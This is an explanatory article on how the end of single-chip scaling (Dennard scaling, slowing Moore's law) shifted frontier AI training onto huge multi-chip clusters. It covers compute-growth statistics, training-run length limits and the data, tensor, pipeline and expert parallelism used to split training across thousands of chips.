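# How the end of single-chip scaling changed who can build frontier AI

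## Why single chips stopped being enough to train a frontier model

Developers train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A fast network lets all the chips work on one calculation. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made neural networks famous. In late November 2026, the largest AI site in the world was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites from satellite images, permits and company documents, puts its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, meaning the combined peak speed of that many Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022.

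The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between AlexNet and Colossus 2. AlexNet was one training run, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users of the Memphis site: SpaceXAI, its competitor Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The site also has fewer physical chips than the headline figure. In June 2026 it held at least 440,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, equivalent to 1.112 million H100s, or about 2.5 per chip. These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its estimate of a site's power capacity an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But even a tenth of Colossus 2 would equal nearly 150,000 H100s, which hardly anyone can get, whereas three academics could get the hardware for AlexNet. The reasons for this change start with the physics of the transistor.

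### Training, parameters and FLOP

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. AlexNet had 60 million of them, and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had 175 billion. Training sets their values. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer (for a language model, the text that actually came next), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with new batches until the developer runs out of data, time or money. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code.

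Both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute. The speed of a chip or a cluster is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. AI chips are processors built for doing this arithmetic in parallel; Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best known. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, breaks training compute down into four factors:

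training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory or waiting for other chips. Constantin gives a range of 30% to 75% at best, and notes that utilisation tends to drop as the number of chips grows.

The H100-equivalent measures peak speed and doesn't account for utilisation. Analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers, a very coarse format, by the H100's rate, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 imply that one H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in that format. On 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, it performs about half as many, 10^15.

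Developers want more training compute because it has improved models at a fairly predictable rate. Constantin cites OpenAI's 2020 finding that ten times the compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the real text, by about 11%. The relation is a power law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a power of roughly −0.05. Each further 11% reduction therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last, so steady progress by this route requires exponential growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Of the four factors in the formula, only the peak speed of a single chip used to rise without effort from developers.

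### When smaller meant faster

A processor is made up of transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on and off. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a small store of electric charge, and the energy ends up as heat. The heat it gives off per second from switching, its dynamic power, is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of ticks per second at which the chip works. A transistor that switches only on some ticks gives off proportionally less.

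Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor and keep it working properly. They divided every length in the device, including the thickness of its layers, by the same factor κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the small device behaves like a scaled-down version of the large one. To test this, the team made transistors with insulating layers 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they rescaled voltage and current by five, the ratio of the two thicknesses, the curves of the two devices nearly coincided, though they thought the current matched so exactly partly by luck.

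In the formula for dynamic power, C falls by a factor of κ in the smaller transistor and V² falls by κ². The device also switches faster, so f can rise by κ. Power per transistor therefore falls by κ², the same factor as its area. Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, an engineer could pack more transistors onto a chip and run them all faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. With κ at about 1.4, each generation brought twice the transistors and a clock 40% faster. Roddy Urquhart of the processor-design firm Codasip gives these figures for the industry's routine in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*. Together, the two gains allowed 2.8 times as much switching from the same area and power.

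### Why clock speeds levelled off

The 1974 paper also describes the exception that eventually ended this scaling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the control electrode, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still flows, falling exponentially with gate voltage at a rate that depends on the temperature and not on the size of the device. At room temperature, cutting the current by a factor of ten requires lowering the gate voltage by at least about 60 millivolts. Dennard and colleagues saw that this "does not scale as desired". Cooling the chip would help in principle, but they noted that the absolute temperature would also have to fall by a factor of κ (for a fivefold shrink, from room temperature to about −213 °C), and the cold would upset the other scaling relations. In 1974, this leakage was a concern mainly for memory chips.

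Thirty years of falling voltages made leakage a worry for everyone. A transistor stays fast at a lower supply voltage only if its threshold voltage falls too. In an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts increases leakage, the current that flows when the transistor is off, about a hundredfold. This current flows even when the chip is idle. At some point the heat from leakage cancels the power saved by the lower supply voltage, so engineers had to stop lowering both voltages. The chip company Rambus notes that once those voltages cannot fall, a new generation of chips cannot reach its full potential speed within the old power budget.

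The table shows side by side how that changes the arithmetic for one shrink by a factor of 1.4, counting only dynamic power.

| After one shrink | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock raised as before | Voltage fixed, heat held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Capacitance of each | 0.7× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 1× |
| Clock frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 0.7× |
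| Heat per unit area | 1× | 2× | 1× |
| Total switching per second | 2.8× | 2.8× | 1.4× |

In the middle column, heat doubles with every generation, and no cooling system can keep up with that for long. In the last column, heat stays constant, but the clock speed has to fall and the gain per generation shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to 1.4. Real designs fell between these two cases, as manufacturers kept clock speeds roughly constant, accepted somewhat more heat and found better materials.

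In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Sutter (2004) described how growth in the maximum clock speed of Intel's processors slowed sharply around the start of 2003. Intel had reached 2 GHz in August 2001, and on the earlier trend it would have been selling a 10 GHz processor by early 2005, but it was selling 3.4 GHz. In mid-2004 the company postponed a 4 GHz chip until the following year, and in autumn 2004 it dropped the plan. Sutter blamed heat, power consumption and current leakage. Urquhart recalls that Intel also cancelled a planned Pentium 5, which was to run at 5 or 7 GHz, because of the heat.

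Sources date the break anywhere from 2003 to 2005, as one would expect, since some use clock speeds and others power density. Either way, programmers lost the "free lunch" of Sutter's title. For decades, their programs had run faster every year on new machines with no effort on their part. After the mid-2000s, a program got most of the benefit of a new chip only if somebody rewrote it to do many things at once.

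### Moore's law and the size of a die

Moore's law is about how many transistors one can buy, not how fast they run, although people often call all this "the end of Moore's law." Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on the most economical chip was doubling at a regular pace, which came to be about every two years. Sutter pointed out that transistor counts kept climbing during the years when clock speeds went flat.

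Dennard scaling and Moore's law are still connected. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, the extra transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That seems right for the decades up to 2005, but it is too strong as a general claim, because transistor counts have kept growing in the twenty years since, on chips that run at limited clock speeds and need increasingly elaborate cooling.

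Moore's law has also slowed, though later and more gradually. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, tabulates how a given circuit changes from one manufacturing generation to the next. The generations are named in nanometres, but the names no longer correspond to any particular length on the chip. All values are relative to the 12 nm generation.

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
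|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The step from 12 to 7 nm cut the cost of a transistor by 38%. The step from 5 to 3 nm cut it by only about 4% and saved no power, although the circuit still became a third smaller. The table also shows the end of Dennard scaling, under which power would have fallen in line with area, to 0.14 of its 12 nm value. Power fell only to 0.43, so a 3 nm chip packed with the same circuits gives off three times as much heat per square millimetre as a 12 nm chip.

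Constantin cites a gloomier series from the consultancy International Business Strategies, in which the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm generation in 2011 and has since risen. The two sets of figures contradict each other on cost, but both show that density has kept improving for buyers willing to pay, while the price advantage Moore had in mind has mostly disappeared. Density matters most for AI chips because their buyers have been willing to pay for it.

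Chip size is also limited, for reasons unrelated to heat or cost per transistor. A processor's circuits sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. To make one, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer. The machine can expose an area of 26 by 33 millimetres at once, a little over 850 mm², and a die normally cannot be larger than that. Big AI chips already use nearly all of this area; *Defying Moore* takes about 800 mm² as the size of such a chip. Designers who want more transistors on one die therefore have to make the transistors smaller, because they can no longer simply make the die bigger.

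Clock speeds stopped rising first, because of heat. Then the largest dies reached the maximum area a lithography machine can pattern in one exposure. Only transistor density kept improving, and each improvement was more expensive.

### What chip makers did instead

The first response was to put several processors, or cores, on one die, which can do more work for the same power. Within limits, a chip that runs at a lower clock speed can also run at a lower voltage. If the two fall in proportion, dynamic power falls with the cube of the clock speed. A core slowed by 20% then needs only about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51), so two such cores together use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times the work.

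More cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. Two 3 GHz cores do not amount to a 6 GHz processor, a misconception to which Sutter devoted a sidebar. Keeping the cores' views of memory consistent takes time, and a program written as one sequence of steps uses only one core. Amdahl's law limits the gain: if a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the whole job more than ten times faster. Most software in 2005 was written as a single sequence, so the new chips did not help it much.

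Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network can be done in parallel. In a typical layer, each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by parameters, and no output depends on another output of the same layer. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs needs a million multiplications, and in principle a chip could do them all at once. During training, the computer can also process many examples at the same time before it adjusts the parameters. The layers have to run one after another, as do the adjustments, but these steps are few compared with the amount of arithmetic inside each one.

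Hardware for this sort of work already existed. A graphics processor computes the colours of millions of pixels by applying the same short calculation to each, so its designers filled the chip with many simple arithmetic units, where an ordinary processor has a few elaborate cores. Researchers mostly trained neural networks on ordinary processors until AlexNet, which was trained on two graphics cards, showed how useful graphics processors could be. The AlexNet paper reported that the network's depth was essential to its accuracy, although it also increased the amount of computation required.

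Chip makers have since specialised their designs further for neural networks, partly by supporting less precise numbers. Scientific computing often needs 64 bits for each number, but neural networks tolerate much less precision because training corrects small errors. A 16-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is less than a quarter of the size. For the same reason, the H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Steven Woo of Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering that AI programmers who run short of bandwidth or energy lower the precision and train the model to cope with it. Chip makers have also added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, as Google's TPU does. *Defying Moore* argues that this kind of specialisation now brings larger gains than smaller transistors do, and that a well-designed 12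 nm chip could beat 5 nm ones at AI work.

That claim rests partly on a model of how much smaller transistors can still speed up a chip once memory is taken into account. Moving a die of fixed size from 12 nm to 3 nm makes room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic units, each about 2.2 times faster, so arithmetic alone could run 14.5 times faster. But suppose that, as in a large language model, only 64% of the running time is arithmetic, 26% is waiting for data from memory, and 10% is small irregular steps that speed up by a factor of about 2.6. After the move, the arithmetic takes 4% of the original time, the waiting still takes 26%, and the irregular steps take 4%. The total is 34% of the original time, a speedup of 2.9 times, compared with the eightfold gain expected over three generations under the traditional reading of Moore's law. The model holds memory speed constant to isolate the effect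 of the transistors. Actual chips have done better because their makers also bought faster memory. Waiting for data still limits how much smaller transistors can help, which is why the memory in an AI chip gets so much attention.

The last response deals with the limit on die size. A manufacturer that cannot make a die larger can put two or more in the same package and connect them so closely that software treats them as one chip. Much of the gain in what the industry now sells as faster chips comes from this extra silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation used at Colossus 2, has two large dies in each package. Each package is rated at 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the gain over the H100 is only about a quarter per die.

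### One chip and 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a size that the largest runs have already passed, and has a single H100. The chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

or roughly 7,900 years.

No foreseeable improvement in chips would make it practical to train the model on just one, since even a chip a hundred times faster would need 79 years. Lengthening the run does not help much either. Constantin, who wrote when the largest models took about six months to train, doubted that firms would find it profitable to spend years on a single model. The field moves so fast that a model that took even two years would be out of date by the time it was finished. The developer therefore has to use more chips. To finish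 the run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it needs about 32,000 H100s, though the number would be 43,000 at 30% utilisation and about 17,000 at 75%. A cluster of any of these sizes is expensive to buy and power. Yet 32,000 H100s have only about 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which could in theory finish the same run in two days if its three users gave up everything else.

Constantin questioned whether adding chips would work when so much of the time goes into moving data. Over twenty years the peak speed of processors had grown 90,000-fold and the bandwidth of ordinary memory only thirtyfold. She calculated that if memory was the binding limit and kept improving at its old rate, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and a model deserving the name GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. She offered this as one scenario and listed several ways around it. OpenAI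 released GPT-5 in August 2025, and training compute has grown more in a single year than the scenario allowed for the rest of the decade. The calculation applied the limits of one chip's memory to the whole training run. In a cluster each chip has its own memory, so 32,000 chips have 32,000 times the memory bandwidth of one, and newer kinds of memory have also increased the bandwidth of each chip. The chips still need a network between them to exchange their results.

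## How much of the growth in training compute came from faster chips

Faster chips account for between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. The rest came mostly from developers using more chips and running them longer.

The lower figure comes from Epoch AI, which studied 63 models released from 2018 onwards. Each was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and Epoch excluded models adapted from earlier ones. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fit on 500 random redraws of the sample to see how much the result depended on particular models. The last two columns of the table follow from Epoch's yearly rates.

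| | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% | 5.6× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% | 14× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% | 8.4× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | | 1,260× |

Because the three factors multiply, we calculate their shares from logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which add up to 1.29. Faster chips therefore supplied 0.34 ÷ 1.29, or 27%, of the doublings in training compute. Their effect on the size of training runs was larger than 27% because growth compounds. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, or 5.6 over five years. If it had stood still for those five years while the other two factors grew as they did, the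 runs at the end would have been 82% smaller.

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch measured directly. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, since the number of chips is available for some models and the training time for others. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate. Utilisation may also have contributed, growing about 1.1× a year, or 7% of the total growth, but only 22 models had an estimate of it, and Epoch left it out.

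The results depend somewhat on which models are included. If only the five largest models at any time are counted, the share of compute growth due to using more chips rises from 40% to 48%. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year.

Even the 1.41× figure overstates the gains from better transistors. Epoch used each chip's peak speed in the number format the developer trained with, so the figure also includes gains from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and from putting two dies in one package.

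### Growth of the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines machines rather than training runs. It fits trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year.

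Chip speed gets a larger share here partly because the leading machines use the newest chips. The starting point probably matters too. In January 2019 the largest system was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research, which already had 27,648 chips, so it left less room for growth in chip numbers than a typical AI developer had at the time. Comparing machines also leaves out how long training runs last. Pilz and colleagues estimate that runs lengthened by 1.4× a year, and including that growth brings chip speed's share to 37%.

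The result is similar for a more recent pair of machines. In September 2024, Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, had the capacity of 100,000 H100s. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had 11 times as much. Each of its Blackwell chips was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which accounts for 38% of the increase on a log scale. But each Blackwell chip contains two dies. The number of dies grew almost ninefold, and faster dies account for only about a tenth of the increase on the same scale.

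The largest sites have recently grown faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year.

Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in the performance each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold, rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so switching to coarser number formats doesn't raise it. The 49% rate may still be a poor guide to the future, because the period covers essentially one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

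The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year, while compute per dollar has grown 1.49× a year. Measured in logarithms, the gain in compute per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and the rest has to come from larger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5× a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the 5× growth in compute, although the figures don't cover exactly the same years.

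### If single processors had kept their old pace

We can test whether clusters grew because chips stopped getting faster by supposing that single-processor performance had kept growing at its fastest rate. According to Hennessy and Patterson's *Computer Architecture* (2012), a standard textbook, that performance grew by about 52% a year from the mid-1980s until 2003. After that it grew by no more than 22% a year, because of heat and because designers had run out of instructions within one program that a processor could carry out at the same time.

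A processor that gets 52% faster each year is 8.1 times faster after five years. Frontier training compute grew about 1,260-fold in the same time, or 700-fold at the low end of Epoch's range. A developer who relied on a single processor improving at that 52% rate would have fallen short by a factor of about 150.

The speed of AI chips has grown by 41% a year, not much more slowly than the 52% a year that processors achieved in their best years. At 52%, developers would have needed 9.5 times as many chips after five years, instead of 14 times as many. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, put the long-run average for microprocessors at 1.4× a year, sustained for more than 40 years, for a total gain of roughly a millionfold. Clock speeds rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, which contributed a factor of more than 1,000 to that gain. AI chips have matched the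 average with hardly any increase in clock speed. Frontier training compute grows by 4.17× a year, fast enough to increase a millionfold in less than ten years.

Even with the full benefit of Dennard scaling, a single AI chip would not have kept up with the growth in training compute. The 52% figure may be too low for this comparison because it describes ordinary programs, and Hennessy and Patterson note that arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point sped up even faster. Full Dennard scaling gives 2.8 times the switching per generation. With a new generation every two years, a chip would have sped up 1.67× a year, or 13-fold in five years. To keep up with training compute, it would have had to double its speed every six months.

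The old pace looks more important over a longer period, because small differences compound. Twenty years of improvement at 52% a year instead of 41% would have made each chip 4.5 times as fast, so about 22,000 chips could have replaced a cluster of 100,000. Very few organisations could have afforded the smaller cluster either.

### Physics or demand

The end of Dennard scaling thus explains the hardware's form (many parallel processors running at moderate clock speeds) much better than its size. Demand more likely explains the size, because each tenfold increase in compute has kept lowering a model's loss by a similar percentage, and developers have been able to raise the money for the next increase.

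Conventional supercomputers improved more slowly than AI machines, though their builders faced the same physical limits. The fastest machine on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers for scientific work, improved by 1.45× a year from 1994 to 2023, according to a study that Pilz and colleagues cite. They attribute the faster growth of AI machines to chips designed for AI and to investment that rose much more quickly. Investment seems to have contributed more, since chip speed in the leading AI machines grew 1.6× a year, which by itself would have made their growth only slightly faster than the Top500's.

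Demand also explains the timing better. Clock speeds had levelled off by 2005, but AlexNet still needed only two graphics cards in 2012. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models grew faster before about 2018 than after it. One possible explanation, which Epoch is not confident in, is a "compute overhang": experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The date of the slowdown also depends on which models one includes. If this explanation is right, the limit on training runs for much of the 2010s was how much researchers chose to spend on them.

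The end of Dennard scaling did a lot to make frontier AI developers compete for power and sites, even if it did not create the demand for compute. Under Dennard scaling, the energy per operation would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 each generation, or 1.67 a year. Pilz and colleagues find that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by only 1.34× a year, while their power needs doubled annually. Over six years, the gap between the two rates of improvement compounds to a factor of nearly four. If Dennard scaling had continued over that period, Colossus 1, which needed about 300 MW in March 2025, might have needed about 80 MW.

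The other difficulty is that demand depends on price. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better infrastructure led to better models, which attracted users and more investment. Without faster chips, the same training runs would have cost several times as much, and the cycle might have stalled early. The logarithmic shares describe how training compute grew, but not what developers would have done with worse chips.

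A developer with faster chips could buy fewer of them, or buy the same number and train a larger model. The second choice looks more likely as long as returns to scale hold and competitors are also training larger models. Faster chips would then have led to larger models on clusters of about the same size.

### The forecast of cheap machines

Some forecasters instead expected AI to wait until ordinary machines were good enough. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing a robot needs to match the human retina and scaled the result up to the size of the brain, arriving at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that, but Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought nobody would use them for AI. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million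 machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available at much lower cost. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense at about $1,000 each, a price he expected them to reach in the 2020s.

The history of the field supported him, since faster hardware had not led to larger AI computations when nobody would pay for them. By his account, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because research groups could afford only small or ageing machines.

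Moravec's price forecast was fairly accurate. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, or $2,600 per 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Moravec's figure was $1,000, which is nearly $2,000 in 2025 money. This comparison makes his forecast look somewhat better than it was, because multiplying short numbers is easier than running general instructions, and the H100 price leaves out the server the chip needs.

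Moravec was wrong about the budgets. A developer can train a model once and then sell its use to millions of people, so the training machine can cost more than one human worker. Moravec described part of this arrangement. He wrote that "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, would do the learning, and the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. But he did not consider how much a company might pay for the factory computer if the copies sold well.

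### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute. They are also the factor most likely to stop contributing, because competitors who start later with better chips and methods can overtake a long run.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and must choose the date S on which to buy chips and start training. The performance a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate g, so the computation per dollar by the deadline is

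F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the performance per dollar at the outset. Waiting makes the chips better but leaves less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length for the run:

T − S = 1 ÷ g

At the original estimate of hardware progress, g = 0.281 a year, the optimum is about 3.6 years. Better training methods shorten it considerably, because each year of delay also makes every operation more productive. Epoch AI later updated the inputs to 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× a year for methods. The logarithms of these rates add up to 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, so the optimum is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49×, it falls to eight months.

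Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the limit on training time is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the main uncertainty is how fast methods improve. Training times for the largest language models have grown by 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Developers can also train for longer than the limit if they accept less from each dollar. In the same formula, a run 50% longer than the optimum gets only 9% less per dollar, which a developer with few chips might accept, while a run twice as long as the optimum gets 26% less.

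Once training time stops growing, more of the growth in training compute has to come from using more chips. If chip speed keeps rising by 1.41× a year and the number of chips by 1.69×, training compute will grow only 2.4× a year. To maintain the trend of 4.17×, developers would have to triple the number of chips each year.

Even the recent growth of the largest sites, 3.3× a year including faster chips, is not quite enough for that. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training run required, so developers have some slack and could give a single run more of a site or spread it over several sites. But with the number of chips tripling every year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would be followed three years later by one that needs more than 800,000.

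## How thousands of chips train one model

Tripling the number of chips each year helps only if they can all work on the same model. Software has to divide every training step among the chips, and the chips have to exchange results before the next step can begin. This exchange can take up a larger share of the time as the cluster grows.

### One training step

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, and for most of the run each training step covered about 16 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The software arranged the chips into 128 groups of 128, and each group, or replica, held one complete copy of the model.

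At the start of a step, each replica received 16 passages of 8,192 tokens. It ran them through the model's layers to get its predictions (the forward pass), then worked back from the errors, last layer to first, to find how a small change in each parameter would affect those errors (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, which has one number for each of the 405 billion parameters. The replicas averaged their gradients over all 16 million tokens, and each made the same adjustment to its parameters, so all 128 copies were identical when the next step began.

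Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a step of this size needs roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a step took about six seconds. Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps, each starting from the result of the one before. One slow or broken chip can hold up all the others, because no replica can continue until the average is complete.

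### Why one chip cannot hold the model

Even a developer with unlimited time would have to split a large model across chips, because it does not fit into one chip's memory. In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter itself takes up 2 bytes as a 16-bit number, and its gradient takes up another 2. The optimiser, which turns gradients into adjustments, uses the other 12. It keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the parameter and two 4-byte running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square.

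A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the developer needs 200 of them just to hold the model. The chips also have to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. Developers can move some of this data to the servers' ordinary memory, but fetching it back takes time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta measured about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

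### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers combine four methods, which differ in what they split and how much the chips then have to send each other.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What travels between them | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the examples | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results of the layer | Several times per layer, in both passes |
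| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Output of the last of those layers, and its gradient on the way back | Once per boundary in each pass, for each small batch |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the sub-networks within a layer | Data for individual tokens | Twice per such layer in each pass |

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that there are only four ways to divide layers made of matrix multiplications among chips. A single multiplication can only be split along the batch of examples or the width of the layer. Any further division has to put different multiplications on different chips, either by layer or by sub-network. Meta also split long passages of text across chips, which the paper counts as a form of data parallelism with some extra communication.

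Data parallelism is the easiest form of parallelism to spread over a large building, since the replicas need to communicate only once per step. The basic version saves no memory, because every replica stores everything. Developers usually divide the optimiser's data among the replicas, so each one updates a portion of the parameters and sends the new values to the rest.

With tensor parallelism, the chips work on the same layer at the same time. If eight chips each hold an eighth of a layer's parameters, each computes only part of the sums that make up the output, and the chips have to add up these partial sums before the next layer can use them. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, a 100-layer network split eight ways by tensor parallelism moves about 90 times as much data between chips as the same network split into 16 pipeline stages. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism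 inside a single server, where eight chips share very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line and has an assembly line's problem, idle stations. The last stage has nothing to do until the first examples have passed through all the earlier ones, and on the backward pass the first stage has to wait. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into m smaller batches that follow one another through the P stages. The share of time a stage spends idle, known as the bubble, is then

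(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and an undivided batch, the chips would be idle 94% of the time. Splitting the batch into 16 smaller ones reduces this to 48%, and splitting it into 64 reduces it to 19%. But with smaller batches, each chip has to reread its parameters from memory more often. Better schedules also reduce idle time. Meta gave each group of chips several separate pieces of the model so that work reached each group sooner, and a method from 2024 can eliminate the idle time but needs about twice the memory.

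Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In these models, many layers are made up of sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it needs the memory of a very large model but much less arithmetic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, describes how such a layer works. The router scores the experts, each token's data goes to the chips that hold its chosen experts, the experts process it, and the chips send the results back to be combined in a weighted sum.

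Any chip may have to send data to any other, so the traffic is hard to keep local. When the experts of a model like DeepSeek-V3 are spread across several servers, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if unoptimised. The router may also send many tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle.

### What it costs to average the gradients

Data parallelism requires the least frequent communication, but even its traffic is too much for an ordinary network. Replicas commonly average their gradients in a ring. With N replicas, each splits its gradient into N pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each replica has the finished total for one piece. Another N − 1 rounds distribute the finished pieces to every replica. In total, each replica receives 2(N − 1) ÷ N numbers per parameter, which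 is close to two whether there are ten replicas or a thousand. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this is the minimum unless the network switches do some of the adding.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 bytes per number, each replica has to receive

70 billion × 2 × 2 bytes = 280 GB per step

Llama 3's cluster had links of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second. One link could transfer the 280 GB in about six seconds. At 100 megabits per second, the speed of a modest home connection, the transfer would take more than six hours, and a million steps would take about 700 years.

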